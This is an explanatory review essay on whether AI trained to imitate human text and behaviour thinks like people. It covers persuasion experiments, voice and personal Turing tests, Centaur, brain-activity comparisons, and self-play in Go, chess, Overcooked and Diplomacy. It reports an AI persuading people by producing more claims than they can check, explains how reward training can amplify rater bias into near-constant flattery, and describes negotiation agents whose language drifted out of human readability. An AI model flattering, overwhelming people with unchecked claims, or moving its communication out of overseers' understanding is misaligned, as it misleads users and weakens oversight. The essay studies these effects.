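|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers estimated how persuasive each person in the first two experiments was, and even the highest estimate was four points below the AI's average. The result therefore did not depend on a few weak human performers.

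In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

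At full speed, the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 at human speed. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims was a weaker predictor, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

These findings make the result weaker evidence of social skill, because a persuader who wins by producing more claims than anyone can check does not have to understand the listener especially well. But speed cannot explain everything, since even at human speed the AI matched some of the world's best debaters after the debaters had trained specifically to compete with it. Most people whose writing appears in a training corpus are not champion debaters, so this counts against the usual worry that imitation stops at the level of the teacher.

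Imitation also explains only part of the AI's success. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier experiments had found that this worked best. Its strategy therefore came partly from outcomes the researchers had measured, and the model did not discover it through its own practice. The human persuaders were free to choose their own approach, and most said they relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. Their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

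The experiment at human speed is also direct evidence against the objection about mimicry. Slowing the AI down made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If its success had depended on passing for a person, we would expect the slower version to have done better.

The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

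The machines have therefore outdone skilled people at one social task, persuading strangers by text in a single conversation. The experiments did not test persuasion between people who know each other, in person or over the phone, where a professional's experience might count for more.

### Empathy

In the charity experiment, participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. They did not know which partner was a machine, so prejudice for or against AI is less likely to explain the ratings.

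The AI's long replies may have contributed to this impression. In the political experiments, participants' ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by 6.8 points when its messages were limited to human length and speed. This may be because a longer message can respond to more of what someone has said. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that high ratings on many questions at once may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

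Canvassers are paid to raise money, not to comfort people, so a machine that outperforms them is not necessarily better than a good counsellor. People can also feel understood for ten minutes without getting better. The counselling equivalent of a donation would be an improvement in a patient's symptoms, measured over months and compared with the results of trained therapists. We cannot tell from the charity experiment whether an AI would pass that test.

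### Conversation by voice

Speech is much harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and answer aloud, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. Twenty-eight people recorded short conversations with them in a studio. In an online game, 397 players then listened to recordings and judged whether one speaker was a human or a machine.

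Players took the machines for human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. None of the nine systems passed. Li and colleagues had collected the judgements by September 2025, so newer voice systems may do better.

The systems' scores were close to people's on logic and on remembering earlier parts of a short conversation, but their speech was too regular, with misplaced emphasis, few natural pauses and hardly any hesitations or breaths. They also did poorly at expressing emotion and at sounding like a person instead of an assistant.

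The test left out the hardest parts of turn-taking. People often interrupt one another, but many of the systems could not imitate this, so Li and colleagues removed many human conversations with interruptions. They also adjusted the pauses between speakers so that a slow reply would not reveal a machine. The systems failed even without these clues, and would probably have done worse in an ordinary conversation.

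Most of these weaknesses concern things that writing leaves out, such as timing and tone of voice, which supports the idea that a model learns mainly what is in its data. But timing and tone are audible, so developers could try to teach models both with more recordings of people talking, without recording anyone's brain.

### Long acquaintance

Fifteen minutes of messages is far short of the weeks or months required by the threshold for long acquaintance, and Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder for machines. Two smaller experiments tested whether a model can fool people who already know the person it is imitating.

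In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model of about seven billion weights to build five imitations of a volunteer, who provided more than 72,000 private messages from ten years of conversations. Some imitations were trained further on the messages, some looked up relevant old messages before answering, and some did both. Judges then saw the volunteer's real answers to 60 questions mixed with the imitations' answers, and ranked them by how likely they were to be genuine.

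Five strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer ranked one of the imitations first more often than the real answers. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years chose the real answers most often. So the same machine could seem convincing or not, depending on how well the judge knew the volunteer.

Further training on the messages captured the volunteer's style, while looking up old messages helped with opinions and preferences, so a convincing imitation needs both. Giving the best imitation more messages, up to about eight years' worth, brought its answers closer to the volunteer's own. Adding older messages made it slightly worse, perhaps because they reflected outdated habits that the machine couldn't tell from current ones.

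Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used live conversation instead. An interrogator, who was a friend or colleague of one of the researchers, chatted for up to ten minutes with that researcher and with an AI that had access to ten years of the researcher's messages. Interrogators identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing. But with so few rounds, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. In another ten rounds, the AI and a human friend pretended to be the researcher, and interrogators chose the AI seven times, which could also be chance.

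The rules limited players to a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. Personal questions would have made the AI too easy to catch, because someone testing a real acquaintance could ask about last year's birthday present.

Other attempts to copy real people suggest that the models often capture a type of person better than a specific individual. Wellyanto and colleagues describe 19 studies that built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' responses correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented (r = 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

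None of these experiments tests the threshold directly. Imitating someone's friend for ten minutes is a different ability from being a coherent companion for months, and a machine could have either without the other. The experiments do suggest that judges become harder to fool as they learn more about the person they think they are talking to.

InstructGPT's training on rankings gives another reason to expect difficulty over long periods. Each exercise in that stage consisted of one request and one reply, and ended when the model got its reward. The training therefore didn't reward the model for remembering a promise or for giving advice that turned out well a month later.

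The same arrangement can encourage flattery. Suppose someone asks for an opinion of a business plan, and the model is equally likely to praise it or to warn that the money will run out. If raters prefer the praise 60 per cent of the time, an accurate reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher, since σ(0.4) is about 0.6. Ignoring the pretraining term, the training objective is at its maximum when

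π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ).

With β = 0.1, the model will choose praise about 98 per cent of the time, whereas a model that only copied the raters' choices would choose it 60 per cent of the time. Training can therefore turn the raters' slight preference for praise into nearly constant praise from the model, even though every rating was sincere.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real raters may value honesty more. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes missed false assumptions in requests. This is a related fault, but it could also come from ignorance. More rankings from the same people would not necessarily remove a bias towards praise, because the raters judge a reply before anyone knows whether the business survived.

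## Does a model trained on human behaviour think like a human?

Language models can predict many human choices, and their internal activity partly resembles activity in the brain's language areas. But they also remember things no person could, and often reach the same answers as people in different ways. Both sides of the argument over brain imitation can claim language models as a success, but the imitation side has the better claim if training on human behaviour also recreates some of the thinking behind it.

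### A model of people in experiments

The most direct attempt to build a model of human thought from behaviour is Centaur, which appeared in Nature in 2025. The preprint, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers built Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In some of the experiments, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing the odds. The researchers rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened.

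They then trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to predict the key presses. The loss was the one used in pretraining, but it counted only the person's responses, so the model gained nothing by predicting the instructions. The researchers left Llama's own weights alone and added a small correction to each layer. Where a layer had calculated XW from its input X, it now calculated

Y = XW + α·X·L₁·L₂.

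L₁ and L₂ are narrow tables of new weights, and α scales their effect. Training them took about five days on one graphics chip. The new weights equalled only 0.15 per cent of the original number, so nearly all of Centaur's weights came from training on ordinary text.

Binz and colleagues trained the model on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table gives the average loss per response, so lower numbers are better. Psychologists designed the cognitive models for particular kinds of task.

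| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines, with a third machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | No comparison |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the cognitive models. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. The logic questions resembled those in an American law school admission test, and the researchers deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

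The cognitive models may have been weak baselines in some of these tests. Each used one set of parameter values for all participants, while Centaur could adjust its predictions based on each person's earlier choices. In the test with three slot machines, the cognitive model used parameter values from a two-machine experiment, and its loss of 0.98 was only slightly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

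Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back into the text. This is a harder test because there are no real person's choices to bring the model back if it drifts away from human behaviour. On a slot-machine task, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored the unfamiliar machine to a similar degree.

### Superhuman memory and missing instructions

According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory. People can usually remember about seven. The researchers could also get it to respond in one millisecond in a test of reaction time.

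A language model can access every digit in its prompt, so its design doesn't limit it to a human memory span. But Centaur is meant to predict what people do, and a good predictor would predict mistakes on a list of 256 digits even if it could reproduce the whole list itself. The memory test therefore shows both that Centaur works differently from a person and that it failed to predict human behaviour.

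In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and his colleagues also object that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that agrees with an analogue one but works completely differently. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Centaur could at best simulate a person without emulating one. Binz and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe turning the model into a theory as the next step. They have already used it to improve one small theory, a simple formula for predicting choices between two products. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula got wrong, then revised the formula until it matched Centaur's accuracy. Centaur can help improve theories in this way whether or not it works like a mind.

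Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices from patterns in the key presses, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, without using the task itself. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

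Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the false ones, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial cues instead of understanding the instructions. But it did significantly worse with every altered version than with the original text, so it must have been using some of what they removed.

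The false order is also an odd test for a model of human behaviour, because the rest of the transcript shows a person who does not follow it. A model predicting that person's next choice might therefore be right to ignore the order, though ignoring it would be a fault in an assistant.

Live Science asked the Centaur team about these results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no reply by publication. In the article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, says that Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the wider project, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text.

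A larger test gives the critics less support. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and removed parts of the text in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of its advantage over guessing a model kept:

R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original),

where k is the number of possible responses, ln k is the loss from guessing, and the two L terms are the model's losses with the altered and original text. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.69. If a model's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.49 when it loses the instructions, R is about 0.84.

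| What the model could read | Average R |
|---|---|
| The full text | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague phrases in place of what the person saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Key presses and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

The models did only slightly worse without the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found. But they did worse than guessing when "a big white square" was replaced with "a shape". Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when given only the history of choices. Oh and Gobet found the same for the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not across the experiments as a whole.

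The negative scores suggest that the strange wording confused the models as well as depriving them of information, so the figures may exaggerate how much the models relied on the details. Another test avoids this problem by changing only the order of the earlier trials. Shuffling them hardly affected the models' predictions when people had to pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial was independent. It did affect the predictions when each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. A model that had learned only to follow sequences of key presses would probably not show this difference.

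Oh and Gobet tested their own reproduction of Centaur rather than the original. On experiments the models had trained on, those with 0.6 to 1 billion weights could match it. But on 18 new experiments, the larger models did much better than the smaller ones, and only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had not trained on human choices. Most of the fourteen were smaller than that model, which put them at a disadvantage. The result still suggests that how well a model predicts people in a new situation depends heavily on what it learned from ordinary text.

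### Assistants become less like people

Some of the best evidence for Centaur comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), in which many of the same researchers gathered a larger dataset of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. On tasks that were not in its training data, Centaur predicted people's responses better than the original Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The gain is modest, but it is hard to explain if Centaur had merely memorised its training experiments.

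The main finding of the 2026 study is that ordinary language models became worse at predicting people when developers trained them further to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. Compared with their pretrained versions, instruction-following models lost an average of 0.11 standard deviations of fit, and reasoning models lost 0.14. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people.

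After the later training, a model's top answer matched the human one less often than before. The gap therefore can't be fully explained by the model becoming more certain while people's answers vary. It was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretrained models pick up people's mental shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This change would be useful in a machine meant to solve problems, but it would make the machine a less accurate imitation of people.

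The researchers also gave the models information about each participant, including age, nationality and education where available, but this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices. The persona in Jones and Bergen's Turing test did help GPT-4.5 pass for human, but seeming human is easier than predicting what a particular person will do.

### How to compare a model with a brain

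Two systems that behave alike may still work differently, so many researchers compare their internal activity. They use the same kind of linear map as in brain-tuning, but leave the language model unchanged. For each site in the brain, they look for a set of weights, w, that minimises

Σ (b − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²,

where b and h are again the brain's and the model's activity for the same sentence. The second term discourages large weights, which could fit the noise in the recordings. The researchers use w to predict the brain's response to sentences they left out of the fitting, and calculate the correlation between prediction and recording.

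Because recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers estimate the highest correlation they could expect, called the noise ceiling, and often divide the model's correlation by it. A correlation of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.40 becomes a score of 0.75.

Binz and colleagues used this method to test whether training on choices had made Centaur's activity more like a brain's. They had fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a version of the spaceship task. Centaur's activity predicted these recordings consistently better than Llama's. In a second test, five people read 1,000 six-word sentences, and Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than Llama's. The difference was barely significant when the researchers pooled all the layers, and not significant in any single layer. Training on choices therefore made the model's activity somewhat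 more like brain activity during choices, but had little effect on its resemblance to brain activity during reading.

Before Centaur, language models had already done well at matching brain activity during reading. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared dozens of models with brain recordings of people reading or listening. The best models came close to the noise ceiling on some recordings, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language areas also work by prediction.

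Later work showed that a high score can have simpler causes. Brain recordings drift slowly, so two sentences from the same passage may have similar recordings just because the person read them close together. If researchers fit w on the first and third sentences of a passage and test it on the second, they could predict the second recording fairly well by averaging its neighbours, without knowing anything about the words. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi and colleagues found that a feature representing only closeness in time could beat language models when researchers split the sentences randomly between fitting and testing. When they kept whole passages apart, sentence length, position and the meanings of individual words explained much of the language models' remaining score. Hadidi and colleagues (2025) also blame fragile methods and overlooked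 confounds for some apparent matches.

Some matches may be real despite these problems. For the choice task, Binz and colleagues fitted their map on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third, so neighbouring trials were not split between the fitting and test data. But a high score shows only that researchers can extract some of the same information from the model and the brain, not that both use it in the same way.

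### When better models become less human

If predicting text forced a network to work like a brain, better predictors should resemble people more. For some measures, the opposite happens.

Readers usually slow down at words they did not expect. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −ln p, where p is the word's predicted probability. This is the same as a language model's pretraining loss for that word. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that surprisal from larger models fitted people's reading times less well than that from smaller ones, although the larger models predicted the text better.

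Large models can be worse than small ones at predicting how people read, partly because training on so much text gives them knowledge and memory that readers lack. Suppose an article mentions an obscure politician by first name. A large model may give the surname a probability of 0.5, for a surprisal of 0.69, while a small one gives it 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.9. Most readers don't know the politician and slow down at the surname, so the small model predicts their behaviour better.

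In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed language models during training. The models' resemblance to the brain's language areas grew mainly as they learned the rules of language. It was less closely tied to their world knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve later. Once the models predicted words better than people, further improvement no longer reliably made them more brain-like.

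The effect of model size is still uncertain. Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 study in which larger pretrained models matched brain recordings better. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict the match once they controlled for the number of internal values available to the linear map, which is usually greater in larger models. Binz and colleagues found in 2026 that newer pretrained models predict people's choices better. This is consistent with the reading results. Greater ability helps a model understand a task, which it needs to do to predict sensible choices, but a model must have roughly a reader's limitations to predict where that reader will hesitate.

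### Does predicting people require more than being one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that the usual description of language models as imitators is misleading, because predicting a text can be much harder than producing it.

Yudkowsky argues that the training objective doesn't limit a model to human intelligence, because a perfect predictor of human text would need abilities that the writers never had. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their prime factors, including "8,633 = 89 × 97". The person who made the list could have chosen 89 and 97 first and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Similarly, scientists learn their results by doing an experiment, but a model reading their paper has to predict those results from the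 description of the method.

This is compatible with the earlier argument that imitation tends to stop at the level of the teacher. A perfect predictor of human text has to predict mistakes as often as people make them. It may need superhuman ability to work out what kind of person is writing and what that person knows, but if it simply continues the text, the result will look like that person's work, mistakes included. Imitation can therefore train abilities that do not show in the model's ordinary answers, and further training with a different reward might bring them out.

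However, a training objective can reward an ability without producing it. A model that cannot factor 8,633 can spread its probability over many primes and incur a high loss on that line. If such lines are rare, learning to factor would lower its average loss very little, so it may never learn. Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor large numbers this way. His argument shows that human ability is not an upper limit in principle, but we need other evidence to know how far beyond it pretraining can take a model.

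Predictors may instead come to resemble people without copying them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that networks tend to represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Two networks might both place a spider closer to a scorpion than to a teapot, because real spiders and scorpions have more in common. People learn about the same world, so the argument could extend to brains.

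This would explain why models trained only on text match brain recordings at all. It would also weaken the case for training on those recordings, since a network could reach the same representations from cheaper data. But the reading-time results suggest the convergence is limited. Two systems may both treat spiders as similar to scorpions and still differ greatly in how much they remember and how they reach a conclusion.

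### Separate networks for language and mathematics

In the human brain, talking and doing mathematics depend on largely different regions. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene (2016) scanned professional mathematicians as they judged whether spoken statements were true, false or meaningless. Statements about advanced mathematics activated areas of the parietal, frontal and lower temporal lobes that also respond to numbers and simple arithmetic. They caused little activity in the classic language areas, which responded to statements on other subjects.

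Brain injuries can show whether a region that is active in a scan is necessary, which the scan itself cannot. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to use language. Some can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. An adult who already knows some mathematics can apparently use it without the language network, though language may well be essential for learning mathematics from other people.

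There is no reason to expect a model trained on brain recordings to become good at mathematics, even if it learned to match the language areas perfectly. The existing brain-tuning experiments used recordings of people listening to or reading stories, so their data contains hardly any mathematical thought. To teach a model mathematics this way, researchers would have to record people working on mathematical problems and concentrate on other parts of the brain.

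The separation matters less when a model is trained on behaviour. Mathematicians use language to write down what the rest of their brain has worked out, so a model trained on their papers learns from the products of both networks through text alone. Having two networks in the brain also doesn't imply that a machine needs two learning methods. Cannell and Byrnes think that much the same learning method operates throughout the cortex.

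A model's hesitations and biases may help when someone wants a conversational partner who seems human, but in mathematics they are only mistakes. In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, reasoning models' answers had already become less like people's after training that rewarded correct answers.

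## When does learning without human examples work, and when does it fail?

Board games come closest to a controlled comparison of the two routes. Researchers can train one program on records of human games and another only on games against itself, then let the two play each other. In Go, the self-taught program won easily. But self-taught programs have often done badly in games that require cooperation with people, even when they worked very well with copies of themselves.

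### Go with and without human games

DeepMind trained one network in its first AlphaGo programs to predict the moves of expert players, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It trained another to estimate who would win from a given position. In March 2016, a program of this kind beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started by playing random moves. Its network takes a board position s and outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. Training repeats three steps.

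1. Before each move, the program searches ahead with 1,600 short simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, and the network evaluates that position. Along the way, the program picks the move a with the highest value of

 Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

 where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried a move, and c controls how much the program explores.

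2. The program plays a move that the search tried often, and continues in this way until the game ends.

3. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

 (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ + k‖θ‖²,

 where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and πₐ is the share of simulations that tried move a. The last term discourages large weights.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 70 per cent and another 10 per cent. If the search finds that the less likely move leads to better positions, it may use 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on that move. Training will then push the network's probability for the move from 10 towards 75 per cent. Engineers also use the middle term of the loss in distillation, but here the teacher is the program's own search, which gets stronger as the network improves.

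After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The 100–0 score exaggerates the case against human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network design each added about 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it had the same network design and training method but started from human games. However, Master also used some hand-coded features, so its match against AlphaGo Zero does not isolate the effect of human data.

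The researchers also trained a network of the same design solely to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. The table compares this network with the self-taught ones on games between professionals.

| Network | Professional moves it predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

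The human-trained network was best at predicting professionals' moves. But when the researchers added search to both, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours. The paper's table clearly shows that the self-taught networks were also better at predicting who would win, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite. The comparison on predicting winners may be unfair, because the researchers gave that task little weight when they trained on human games.

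This experiment shows that a program can become superhuman at Go without human games. It leaves open whether starting from human games does any harm, because it compares imitation alone with self-play alone.

The self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, was also less alien than its results might suggest, since its first choice matched the professional's move about half the time. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. But it learned about ladders, long chains of forced captures, only late in training, whereas beginners are taught them early.

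### Chess programs that play like people

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method from Go to chess and shogi. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) instead introduced Maia, a chess program that learned from human games to predict the move a person would make. Maia matched human moves much more often than existing chess engines did, although the best engines play far better than any person.

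Each version of Maia learned to imitate players of a particular strength from roughly 10 million online games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that three versions predicted between 51 and 53 per cent of the moves made by the players they imitated.

The weakest versions of Maia seem to play better than the people they imitate, because choosing the most common move averages away each player's individual mistakes. The strongest version plays hundreds of Elo points worse than the people it imitates, except in very fast games, because strong players calculate ahead when they have time and Maia does not. Imitation can therefore leave a system below its teacher's level, not just at it, if the teacher's skill depends on thinking that the moves do not show.

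Adding search made the strongest Maia better at chess and more human. With suitable settings, its accuracy in predicting human moves rose from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent, and versions with search won more than 85 per cent of their games against the same network without it. But accuracy fell to 52.4 per cent when the search gave too little weight to Maia's original probabilities, so too much planning can make an imitation of a strong player less human. A later program, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one model for players of different strengths.

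### Why a perfect strategy can fail with a partner

Go and chess are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every finite game of this kind has an optimal strategy, π\*, such that

u(π\*, σ) ≥ V for every opponent's strategy σ.

Here u is the player's average result, and V is the result when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, the optimal strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone, even someone who always picks rock. An opponent's mistakes never hurt an optimal player and sometimes help, so a program that finds the optimal strategy by self-play doesn't need to know anything about how people play.

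Cooperation is different. Suppose two players must choose between conventions A and B, such as which side of a corridor to walk on. They score 1 if they choose the same convention and 0 otherwise, and 90 per cent of people use A. An agent that chooses A with probability p will score, on average,

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

An agent trained on human examples will always choose A and score 0.9 with people. In self-play, two agents score 1 whether they both choose A or both choose B, so nothing in training favours the human convention. A self-taught agent that settled on B scores 0.1 with people. More self-play will not help, because the agent already has a perfect score with its copies.

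Mistakes are also more dangerous in cooperation. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent makes a choice that earns both partners 8 points if the person responds well. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the lowest possible score.

### Negotiators that stopped using English

Language depends on conventions more than almost anything else people do. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), researchers collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people bargained over a set of items. They first trained a model to imitate the dialogues. It wrote fluently but negotiated badly because it compromised too readily.

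The researchers then used self-play to improve it. According to *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), the model negotiated with a fixed copy of itself and received a reward for the points it scored. This reward depends only on the deal, so if an odd phrase gets a better deal from the copy than a normal sentence does, training makes the odd phrase more likely, whether or not a person would understand it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* cites the work as a case in which self-play produced uninterpretable language even though the agents did well at the task.

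To prevent the drift, the researchers alternated between self-play and further training on the human dialogues. The resulting agents outperformed agents trained only to imitate people in negotiations with humans. The agents therefore needed human examples throughout training, but their bargaining skill came partly from self-play.

Rewards alone cannot reveal this drift, so later researchers measured it separately. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same negotiation data and reported each model's perplexity as well as its reward. Perplexity is the exponential of the pretraining loss, measured on human replies. If perplexity and reward both rise, the model is getting better deals in language that is less like a person's.

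### Cooks that worked well only with themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation without language in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both get the same reward for each soup. The kitchens are cramped, so the cooks can block each other, and in some kitchens neither can make a soup alone.

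The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, with about 16 recordings for each kitchen, and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. They used one as a practice partner and the other as a stand-in for a new person in the test.

Agents trained by self-play did extremely well when paired with themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even a plain imitator. The best agent was trained by reinforcement learning with the practice partner, and the imitator usually fell between it and the self-play agents. The simulated person's mistakes do not fully explain the gap, because an agent trained with that same simulated person did much better than the self-play agents.

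Some self-taught agents failed because they acted as if their human partner would follow the most efficient plan. Suppose the person is next to a finished soup and a pile of dishes, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The most efficient plan may be for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup. If the person picks up a dish instead, the agent may still go for a dish too, and nobody fills the pot.

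In games with real people, the agent trained with the human model did better than the self-taught ones in most kitchens, but the advantage was smaller and statistically significant in only some. The experiment is therefore good evidence that self-play can produce poor partners, but weaker evidence of how large the problem is. The human model was crude, and sometimes got stuck walking into its partner until a hand-written rule made it take a random action. The fact that it still helped is encouraging for the imitation side.

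### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game where players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players move at the same time, and one player's army can support another's attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send each other messages. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play for both a two-player version and the full seven-player game. The rules and training method were nearly the same for both, but players needed allies only in the seven-player game.

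DORA beat top human players over 26 two-player games, scoring 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The human players could practise against it first.

The next table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. An agent exactly as good as its six opponents would score 14.3 per cent. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot adds search to what it learned from human games.

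| One copy of | With six copies of | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run played alone |
| Agent that began with human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human data | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did better than average with the weaker imitators, so it could play reasonably well with some human-like players. But its 11 per cent score with SearchBot was lower than we would expect from an agent that could beat the best people at the two-player version. SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA, which suggests that each had learned to cooperate in a way the other did not recognise.

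The two runs of DORA provide the clearest evidence for this explanation. They used the same method and differed only in their random starting points, yet the agent from each run did badly among copies of the other. In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack. If one group always supports from the north and another always attacks from there, a player who moves from one group to the other will keep failing to match its allies' orders, however well it understands the game.

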